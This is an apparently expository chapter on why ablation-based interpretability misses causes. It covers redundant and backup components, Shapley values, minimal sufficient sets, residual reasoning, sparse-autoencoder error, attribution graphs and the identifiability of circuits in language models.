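Mueller argues that interpretability researchers miss causes in predictable ways because they test each component by asking what would happen without it. One obstacle is *overdetermination*, in which several causes act at once and each is enough to produce the effect. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, yet it seems absurd to say that neither broke it. In a network, two neurons might each push a third close to its maximum on their own, so removing just one of them makes little difference.

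In *pre-emption*, one cause acts first and stops the other from having any effect. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. Ablation reveals the first cause only to the extent that the backup falls short. If the backup is perfect, the bottle breaks with or without Suzy's throw, so Mueller is too optimistic in saying that ablation would reveal the first cause. Mueller adds that ablation would reveal the backup only after the first cause had been removed.

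Mueller does not draw on Mill's chapter on the intermixture of effects, although Mill had already seen much of the problem. Discussing why nations prosper, Mill wrote that when prosperity occurs without some circumstance, we can conclude that the circumstance isn't always necessary, "but not that, when present, it does not contribute its share". Likewise, if a behaviour persists after a feature is ablated, the feature may still contribute to the behaviour when present. Mill's claim that plurality of causes does not affect the method of difference therefore holds only when the comparison shows an effect.

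Mueller's other obstacle is that dependence may not carry through a chain of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have been fine without it. In our model, praise words might activate both a "good review" feature that raises the score and a second feature that lowers it by the same amount. Praise would then affect "good review", and "good review" would affect the label, but praise would not affect the label.

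Mueller repeats the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's sufficient condition for the first item in a three-item causal chain to be a cause of the last. The condition is that the first item can bring about every value of the middle one, and that every path from the first to the last passes through the middle one. Single neurons and features will rarely meet this condition, because a network has so many parallel paths. The whole residual stream at a given layer might, but it is too coarse a unit to explain much.

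Broken chains matter because many circuit searches keep only components that affect the final output. Researchers had used such a search to find how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists, and one feature in their circuit, which represented "the next item", appeared to have no earlier cause. Mueller repeated the search to explain that feature's activation instead of the final output. He found earlier features for particular numbers, which fed into features for sequences of numbers and then into features for increasing sequences. He also found a feature for citations, which may reflect the texts used in the search more than how the model counts. Keeping every local link would make the circuit too large to understand, so Mueller recommends keeping some of them and testing on more varied text.

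In 2024 Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that parallel causes usually each add something measurable. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, have since reported many redundant connections in GPT-2 Small. They searched for circuits by removing connections and again by restoring them, and called a connection redundant if only restoring it had an effect. Removing one redundant connection changed the output little, which partly follows from this definition. A more informative result is that redundant connections into the same component almost all came from heads with the same function, while connections that were needed together typically came from heads with different functions.

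### Compensation after ablation

The evidence for backup is stronger. In the names task, three attention heads in GPT-2 Small do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues removed groups of heads and found that others take over when these three are gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven separate removals.

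Similar compensation also occurs when language models recall facts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer made another compensate. This surprised them because the models had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might train it to work despite damage.

Rushing and Nanda then studied single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They compared how much a head adds directly to the correct token's score with how much that score falls when the head's output is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. This repair occurred for many heads in later layers, in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes later components more than made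 up the loss, and the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair is a side effect of how language models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before reading it. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, the backup heads in the names task still gained about 80% as much importance, so rescaling can't be the main explanation there.

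A second mechanism is the reactive suppression described above. Two heads in GPT-2 Small suppress the name that the copying heads promote. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), they have less to suppress once the copying heads are removed, and this accounts for 39% of the repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair works this way. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed these neurons' values in steps, from normal to the values for the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of 81 later components at each step. Of these components, 52 pushed against the main neurons, 16 passed their signal on, and 13 had no reliable relationship with them.

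The contributions changed roughly in proportion to the signal. If a component had switched on only as a backup, its contribution would have stayed level and then jumped. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposing components are always active, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. They fitted a straight line to each component's contributions at three steps, and the lines predicted its contributions at steps in between fairly well. This is close to what Mill meant by deducing a mixed effect from the laws of its causes.

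The theory may not cover every kind of backup. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output favours or suppresses words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not be typical, and they studied only one kind of question in detail. The backup heads in the names task also differ from one another. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the logit difference falls when each backup head is ablated, first with the three copying heads present and then without them. Removing the copying heads increased one backup head's contribution from 0.05 to 0.31. Another head went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Three of the heads that most resemble the copying heads hardly changed, so they seem to be ordinary contributors.

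### Testing components together

The simplest remedy is to test every pair. In the first table, removing A and R together has an effect of 4, although their separate effects add up to 0, which reveals the redundancy. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, which is a manageable number. But if three components can each produce the behaviour, removing any two leaves the third, so finding them requires testing groups of three, and there are 487,344 of those.

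Removing a larger group takes only one run, if the investigator can guess which components belong together. Hu and colleagues describe such an experiment on mice preparing to make a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in either half of the brain, the other half soon restored the preparatory activity there, but when they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover in time.

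Removing a group of components can mislead if some of their effects cancel out. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the names circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads support the right name when the circuit is working and push towards the wrong one when it isn't.

Gong and colleagues search for backups with a method that takes less compute. The investigator removes the known causes, then removes each remaining component in turn and checks whether removing it now has a larger effect. This takes about two runs per candidate, compared with one for ordinary ablation. The method ranked the eight backup heads above most others, with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary ablation. Freezing the eight top-ranked heads at their normal values, so that they couldn't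 compensate, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90.

The method needs the right starting set. When Gong and colleagues began by removing three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, worse than chance. In tests on several mechanisms, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. The method also doesn't help with the first table, where no single removal reveals either cause, so the investigator has no starting set.

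Restoring components as well as removing them helps in that case, because restoring either A or R to a run that lacks both brings the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend doing both, as does Mueller, and Chen and colleagues built both into three existing search methods. The combination takes little extra work, but it fails on nested causes. Suppose the model needs either A and C together, or R and the first person (D) together. Removing A from a review with all four changes nothing, because R and D are enough, and restoring A to a review with none of them also changes nothing, because C is still missing.

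Comparing the effects of restoring and corrupting a head also shows when a single test is unreliable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring one of the copying heads to a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, while corrupting it in a clean run lowered it by only 0.29. The gap depends on the inputs. When the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, the two tests' rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads had a correlation of 0.92. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. However, agreement between the tests doesn't rule out a backup. The head whose effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 had shown a gap of only 0.07.

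### Averaging over many subsets

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. To calculate it for a set of features, start with all of them removed, add them back one at a time in some order, and record how much each one changes the result. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For two features there are only two orders:

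| Case | A added first | A added second | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or R is enough | A adds 4, then R adds 0 | R adds 4, then A adds 0 | A = 2, R = 2 |
| The model needs A and C | A adds 0, then C adds 4 | C adds 0, then A adds 4 | A = 2, C = 2 |
| A and G cancel | A adds 3, then G adds −3 | G adds −3, then A adds 3 | A = 3, G = −3 |

The values always add up to the total effect, so the totals of 0% and 200% don't arise. But the first two rows have identical values, even though removing A would leave the effect intact in one case and eliminate it in the other. To predict the result of an ablation, an investigator also needs the interaction.

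Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used Shapley values to divide the performance of image classifiers among their components. They chose this method because it is the only way to divide the total that gives zero to components that never matter, treats interchangeable components equally, and adds up correctly when a performance measure is itself a sum. In a network with 17,216 filters (units that each detect one visual pattern), removing the 10 with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect.

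Calculating Shapley values exactly for n features requires a run for every subset, or 2ⁿ runs, so researchers estimate them from random orderings of the features. On a smaller network, ordinary sampling took about 100,000 samples per filter. Ghorbani and Zou reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters by concentrating on those that might belong in the top 100. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses both kinds of approximation.

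Averaging can also hide a component's effect when that effect changes direction. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, the 118 heads outside the circuit contributed 1.44 when the circuit was intact and −1.08 when it was ablated. If we treat the circuit and the other heads as two players, the Shapley value of the other heads is the average of those numbers, 0.18. This makes them look almost irrelevant, although they affect the result in both cases. The average also gives weight to states in which much of the network is missing, which no real input would produce.

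### Finding the smallest sets that are enough

An investigator can instead look for *minimal sufficient sets*, which are sets of features that produce the behaviour by themselves but stop doing so if any member is removed. These sets distinguish the two cases that the Shapley value cannot tell apart. If A or R alone is enough, the minimal sets are {A} and {R}, but if the model needs both A and C, the only minimal set is {A, C}.

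A pruning algorithm can find one such set in n runs. But which set it finds, {A} or {R}, depends on the order of removal, and its output does not show that there was an alternative. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that fully reproduces a model's output keeps one connection from each group of redundant ones, so a search that favours small circuits will tend to discard backups.

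This also makes the results unstable. Chen and colleagues ran a mask-training method repeatedly on the names task with different random starting values, looking for circuits of 1,000 connections. On average, two circuits found using removal alone differed by about 90 more connections than two found using both removal and restoration.

Repeating the search in different orders can reveal other minimal sets, but finding all of them may take up to 2ⁿ runs. Features that suppress the behaviour tend to be missing from every set, because removing them doesn't make the behaviour disappear. The investigator has to look for these separately by checking which removals strengthen the behaviour.

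The table gives the number of altered runs for each input:

| Method | Runs for n candidates | Runs for 20 candidates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each one | n | 20 | Backups and alternatives |
| Removing and restoring each one | 2n | 40 | Alternatives that are themselves combinations |
| Removing singles and pairs | n(n + 1)/2 | 210 | Three or more alternatives |
| Removing known causes, then each of the others | About 2n | About 40 | Alternatives when no cause is known yet |
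| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | 1,000n | 20,000 | Whether causes are alternatives or work together |
| One minimal sufficient set | n | 20 | Backups, alternatives and suppressors |
| Every minimal sufficient set | Up to 2ⁿ | Up to 1,048,576 | Suppressors |

If the list is short enough, the investigator can test every combination of features and find the complete rule, including alternatives, combinations and suppressors. For ten features and 400 reviews, this takes about 410,000 runs.

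The investigator shouldn't choose the ten by removing features one at a time, because that would leave out the redundant causes. Recorded activations are a better guide, since a redundant cause can still be active whenever the behaviour occurs, even if removing it alone changes nothing.

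## Subtracting what is already explained

With Mill's method of residues, an investigator who already knows what some of the features do can avoid testing every combination. The investigator calculates those features' share of the effect, then looks for the cause of the rest.

### Calculating the missing instance

The method of difference needs a case without the suspected cause. In the method of residues, the investigator works out what would have happened in that case. Mackie describes the reasoning in *Mill's Methods of Induction*. Suppose a model's logit difference is 4 on a review with praise words (A), exclamation marks (B) and the first person (D), and we know from established laws that B and D would give 1 without A. The remaining 3 then occurs with A and not without it.

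Nobody has observed the second case, so the conclusion depends on the laws being correct. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, even after astronomers allowed for the known planets. They attributed the difference to an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, and some astronomers attributed this to another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. But Vulcan doesn't exist, and Mercury strayed from the prediction because Newton's laws were slightly wrong. General relativity accounted for its orbit in 1915.

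Mill raised two objections to using the method in politics. His example was someone who subtracts the effects of every other cause of England's prosperity and attributes what remains to trade restrictions. First, an investigator can subtract the effects of a few causes, but never those of "all causes except one". Second, the investigator would have to deduce the other causes' effects, and anyone who could do that could deduce the effect of trade restrictions in the same way, without subtracting.

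Both objections are weaker for a neural network, because it has a finite number of components and an investigator who doubts a calculation can usually check it by running the case. But Mill's first objection still applies when the causes are features, because no one has a complete list of them.

### Splitting a score into contributions

Language models invite subtraction because every attention head and block of neurons adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales this total to a standard size, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by a set of output weights to get each token's score. *Direct logit attribution* uses this to split a score among the components. Leaving out some fixed steps, the formula is:

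contribution of a component = (its output ÷ s) · w

Here, s is the number the model divided the total by, and w is the list of output weights for a token. For a logit difference, w is one token's weights minus the other's.

Suppose that w is (10, 5) for "positive" minus "negative", and that the model normalises by dividing the total by its length. The three outputs below add up to (3, 4), which has a length of 5:

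| Component | Output | Contribution | Fall in the score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input words | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.1 |
| Attention heads | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.7 |
| Neurons | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| Total | (3, 4) | 10 | |

The contributions add up exactly to the score, so if we know that the words contribute 2 and the attention heads 4, we can subtract these from 10 and correctly get 4 for the neurons. But if we deleted the neurons' output from the total, the total would become (3, 0), the model would divide it by 3 instead of 5, and the score would still be 10.

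Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this discrepancy in GPT-2 Small. They compared each attention head's contribution with the change in the score when they subtracted the head's output from the final total and normalised again. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. They then replaced normalisation with division by a constant and fine-tuned the model to adapt, and the discrepancy fell to zero. After the same amount of fine-tuning with normalisation kept, it was 58%. The model without normalisation predicts text almost as well as the original, but its internals differ, so explanations of one may not fit the other exactly.

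Direct logit attribution also measures only what a component adds directly to the output. An early head that detects a repeated name may matter mainly because later heads read what it wrote, and the formula attributes that effect to the later heads.

It can also give a component too much credit. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a small four-layer model in which six third-layer heads remove about 90% of what one first-layer head wrote. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the formula credits the first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But the head got the same credit when the researchers fed it unrelated text, so the head wasn't using the sentence to predict the word.

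On ordinary text, the later heads cancelled an average of 61% of the early head's apparent contribution. If an investigator subtracted that contribution, part of the remainder would just be the later heads cancelling it. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking such results with activation patching, which includes indirect effects.

### When causes interact

Subtraction can also mislead when the laws are correct and the list is complete. Suppose two features, x and y, produce an output according to this rule:

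output = 2x + y + 3xy

| x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |

An investigator who knows that x produces 2 by itself subtracts this from the combined effect of 6 and credits y with the remaining 4, although y produces only 1 by itself. Starting with y instead would leave 5 for x. The two features together produce 3 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the investigator credits this extra 3 to whichever feature comes last.

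The figure of 4 still correctly measures how much y adds when x is present, but we can't assume that y adds 4 everywhere. Mackie makes the same distinction. In four of his eight grades of assumption, the cause can't be a combination, so the remainder is the effect of the last candidate acting alone. If combinations are possible, the remainder is only that candidate's effect when the others are present.

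One more run, with y present and x absent, would reveal the problem here. Problems like this are harder to find with more causes, because 20 features have 20 separate effects but up to 1,048,555 interactions. A large remainder might therefore contain no new cause.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder leaves a remainder every time it rebuilds an activation. Researchers often call this reconstruction error "dark matter". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, collect published estimates of its size. Autoencoders that Anthropic trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35%. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a formula fitted to autoencoders of different sizes gives the unexplained share as:

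0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^−0.317

The unexplained share is about 31% with 16,384 features and 22% with a million. If the trend continued, even an unlimited number of features would leave 18.6% unexplained, though this extrapolates well beyond the sizes anyone tested.

The linear formula comes from *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), which tested whether the error was just noise by trying to predict it from the original activation. For autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the formula explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length, and between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error itself, which has a direction as well as a length. Larger and smaller autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same tokens.

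Engels and colleagues then divided the error into the part their formula predicted and the part it didn't. In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the other part stayed about the same size. A new autoencoder trained on the predictable part left 54% of it unexplained, compared with 59% for the other part, and its features were slightly easier to interpret. They concluded that the predictable part contains more features that a larger dictionary could learn. The rest may be impossible for any dictionary of this kind to capture. These differences are modest, and Shi and colleagues point out that a predictable error need not consist of interpretable features.

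The autoencoders for Gemma 2 gave reconstructions about 10% shorter than the originals, so part of the error comes from known features with values that are too low, rather than from missing information. Engels and colleagues checked that this shrinkage accounted for only part of the error they could predict.

We also can't tell from the size of the error how much it affects the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split a model's representations of concepts into two parts. One part, chosen for its influence on the words the model was likely to produce, held only 6–7% of the variance. Replacing this part with the corresponding part for another concept put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced everything else. The experiment shows that a small remainder could contain most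 of a cause, although it didn't use a sparse autoencoder.

### Keeping the error in the circuit

Researchers can find out how much a behaviour depends on the error by treating it as one more component. *Sparse feature circuits*, a method from Marks and colleagues, represents each activation as its features plus an *error node*, then uses attribution patching to estimate how much each feature and error node affects the output. Shi and colleagues report that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged the circuits, while removing those from attention heads and neurons did less harm.

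*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study from an AI Safety Camp project, examined one of these circuits in Gemma 2 2B. The model has to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers measured performance on a scale where 1 is the full model's logit difference and 0 is the logit difference when every component is set to its average value.

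Replacing most of the residual stream's error nodes at the last word with averages reduced performance to 0.13. Restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, while keeping the averaged error nodes, raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the error nodes' effect therefore came from helping later layers compute features that the dictionary does contain.

A reader of the study suggested that later layers may fail because removing the errors puts the network in an abnormal state, even if the errors held no relevant information. But copying only the error nodes from a sentence that needs the other verb form pushed the model towards that form, which suggests that the errors do carry information about the sentence. Both explanations could be partly right.

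Anthropic's *attribution graphs* apply the same idea to whole models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the outputs of a model's neurons instead of rebuilding its activations. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the neurons' outputs in that layer and all later ones. To build a graph for a prompt, the researchers:

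1. Replace the neurons with the transcoder's features.
2. Add error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Hold the attention patterns (which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones) and the normalisation at their values from the original run.
4. Calculate how much each word, feature and error node contributes to each later feature and to the output.

Step 3 makes the contributions add up, as fixing s does in direct logit attribution. Step 2 guarantees that the output matches the original model's on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features are the right ones. Without the error nodes or the fixed values, a transcoder with 10 million features chose the same next token as an 18-layer model on only 50% of test prompts. These were moderately difficult prompts, which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's average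 reconstruction error was 11.5%. A transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the role of the error nodes in two ways. The *completeness score* is roughly the share of the inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input words rather than to error nodes.

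| Measure, 18-layer model | Separate transcoder for each layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Average number of steps in a path | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but longer paths have more steps at which errors can enter. As a rough check, if 80% of the input at each step is explained, the share still explained after 2.3 steps is 0.8^2.3, or 60%. For the separate transcoders, 78% per step over 3.7 steps gives 0.78^3.7, or 40%. Both results are close to the measured replacement scores.

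Even the better score leaves 39% of the influence unexplained, and the error nodes don't capture everything that is missing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer to a feature for text following option B. It doesn't show how the model identified option B, 1945, as correct, because that depends on attention patterns, which the method takes as given. According to Shi and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on that model. Attribution graphs have nonetheless spread beyond Anthropic, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

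### Finding a gap and filling it

An investigator can treat a remainder as a sign that the explanation is incomplete, or attribute it to the one candidate still unaccounted for. The first use is sound, as long as "incomplete" covers interactions and mistaken laws as well as missing causes. The remainder can also show where to look. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph couldn't explain the refusal, but it showed which part of the input the features had failed to describe.

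Sometimes a better list of features explains some of what was left over. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. On such text, they left a smaller error than general-purpose autoencoders did, and less of that error was linearly predictable. This suggests that part of the general-purpose autoencoders' error consisted of medical features they had missed.

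But a small remainder doesn't show that the list is right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. One common design captured 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the features. Two other designs did about as badly, though TopK recovered 99.9%.

The investigator can credit the remainder to the last candidate only if the effects add up and the list of candidates is complete. Suppose our invented model gives a long review a logit difference of 4. Under the investigator's laws, praise words contribute 1, while exclamation marks, film as the topic and the first person contribute nothing. Only length (E) is left on the list, so the investigator credits it with the remaining 3. But that 3 actually comes from the reviewer recommending the product (R), which isn't in the dictionary.

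Two further runs would show the mistake. In the first, the investigator gives E its value from a short review, and the score stays at 4. In the second, they leave the features alone and copy in the reconstruction error from a matching review without a recommendation, and the score falls to 1. The missing cause must be somewhere in the error. To find out what it represents, the investigator can repeat the second test on many reviews and use the method of agreement again, looking for what the reviews with the largest falls in score have in common.

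## Deciding how strong a causal claim the evidence supports

When an investigator claims that praise words (A) cause our invented model to label reviews "positive", "cause" could mean several things, and each needs different evidence. Joshi and colleagues separate these meanings using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one.

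### Three levels of claim

*Association* is the lowest level. In the 400 reviews used earlier, the model labelled 90% of those with praise "positive", compared with 10% of the others. An investigator can support this kind of claim with only recorded runs and some new reviews to check that the pattern holds. We can then guess the label from A correctly about nine times in ten, but we can't conclude that any later layer uses A or that the label would change without it.

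A claim about *intervention* concerns what happens, usually on average, when someone changes A. Suppose the investigator takes the 180 reviews with praise that the model labelled positive, sets A to zero in each, and finds that 108 labels change. We can accept that setting A to zero changes the label in 60% of such reviews. This doesn't show that A is the only cause, or that the figure would be the same for other kinds of review or if A were set to a different value.

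*Counterfactual* claims are about one run. If a customer asks why the model labelled "I loved this film!" positive, the investigator can't answer with the 60% figure, because this review may not be among the 108. The investigator has to rerun this review with A changed, and the result applies only to this review.

What would have happened without the praise also depends on what the investigator holds fixed. If the investigator sets A to zero and leaves everything else in that layer unchanged, the label might still be "positive", because the review contains no complaints. But a reviewer who hadn't loved the film might have complained about it, and then the label would be "negative".

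Joshi and colleagues describe Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual questions. The investigator works out which hidden factors produced the actual run, makes the hypothetical change, and calculates the result with those factors held fixed. In their view, activation patching carries out only the second step, so most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

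That seems too strict when the claim is about a single activation. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but an investigator with a network's input and weights can run it both with and without a change to the activation, because nothing else affects the output. If the model picks its words at random, the random numbers must also stay the same. The objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept, as the two answers about praise show.

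### Claims worded too strongly

Authors often word their claims at a higher level than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues used a language model to compare wording with method for 185 claims from 50 papers. For 53.5% of the claims, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method supports. Typical examples were calling the result of a patching experiment "the circuit", or saying that a model "encodes" something because a probe could detect it.

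The exact rate is uncertain. When seven language models repeated the classification, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The study measured only wording, so it doesn't show that the findings were wrong. Its materials are also inconsistent about "encodes", which is at the highest level in the instructions for classifying claims and at the lowest in a checklist for authors.

The safest way to judge a causal claim is by what the investigator changed and measured, not by the verb used. For instance, Cirillo and colleagues call an activation "causally responsible" for a behaviour if patching it shifts the prediction, so readers who know this definition can read the phrase as a claim about an intervention.

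### When several explanations pass the same tests

Evidence at the right level can still fit several explanations. A quantity is *identifiable* if every explanation that fits the evidence gives it the same value. For example, recordings of our model fit both a network that uses A and a network that ignores it. Removing A would have a large effect in the first network and none in the second, so recordings can't identify that effect. Ablating A can identify it, but not the route by which A affects the label.

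Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

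There is more than one way to calculate XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second", and answer 1 if either is true. An explanation of the network has to specify the method and which neurons carry out each step. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways:

- *Circuit first.* They listed the possible subnetworks and ran each one alone. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations. There were 536 ways per subnetwork on average, or 45,543 in total.
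- *Algorithm first.* They took two methods of calculating XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the steps. To test a match, they changed the neurons' values and checked that the output changed as the method predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method.

The first total may overstate the problem. The search didn't require circuits to be minimal, so some could differ only by a connection that does nothing. The second result is harder to dismiss, because one network passed a strict causal test for two different algorithms.

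As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in circuit-first searches and from 8 to 3,700 in algorithm-first ones. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but preferring simpler explanations still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

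These networks are very different from language models, where nobody can list all the explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that if the problem disappears at larger scales, someone needs to show why.

The study is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to have found *the* mechanism, but not to doubt that removing A changes 60% of the labels, because any acceptable explanation has to agree with that result. A less detailed claim may be safer. Hu and colleagues cite research in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed.

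### Checks that a program can run

A result may also depend on the investigator's choice of inputs, comparisons or settings. A program can test this by repeating the experiment with different choices.

The inputs are the easiest thing to vary. The investigator should repeat the ablation on reviews that weren't used to find A, including kinds missing from the original 400. If removing A changes 60% of labels on film reviews but only 10% on toaster reviews, the claim should be limited to film reviews.

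Baselines show how large an effect to expect from an arbitrary feature. A program can pick 99 random features that are about as active as A, set each to zero in the same reviews, and count how many labels change. If A were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of having the largest effect. The investigator must have chosen A using other reviews, to avoid the multiple-testing problem described earlier.

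Probes need baselines too. In a 2019 experiment described by Joshi and colleagues, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict randomly assigned labels. The probes were often accurate, apparently because they had memorised the labels. A probe's accuracy on a real property therefore means little unless it is well above its accuracy on random labels. Investigators can also use a network with random weights as a baseline for their whole procedure, as Heap and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders.

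In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits vary when someone repeats the search, using three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They calculated the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. For instance, two circuits of 20 connections each, with 15 in common, have an overlap of 15/25, or 0.6.

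| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Inputs on which the circuit and the full model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The same examples, randomly resampled | 0.56 | 44% |
| New examples from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling means drawing examples at random from the original set, so that some appear several times and others not at all. (The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it leaves out one task.)

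Some of this variation is real. When the researchers calculated each connection's effect exactly, one input at a time, the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the average effect. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the average.

Changing the settings could matter even more. In a task where Llama must name a year later than the one in the prompt, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections and another produced a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only 3 connections, even though they disagreed with the full model at similar rates, each on about 20% of inputs. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap averages above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

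For a single feature, the investigator can resample the reviews and report the range of effects. With 108 of 180 labels changed, about 95% of resamples would give a share of changed labels between 53% and 67%.

Statistical tests can also compare a circuit with an ideal one. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input.
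- *Independence.* Once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
- *Minimality.* Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks built from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
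| Continuing a repeated sequence, small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing documentation for code, small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names task, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Naming a later year, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The names circuit failed every test, but it is not arbitrary, because it reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. It failed the minimality test because it includes unnecessary connections, and the researchers could remove about 20% of them with little effect.

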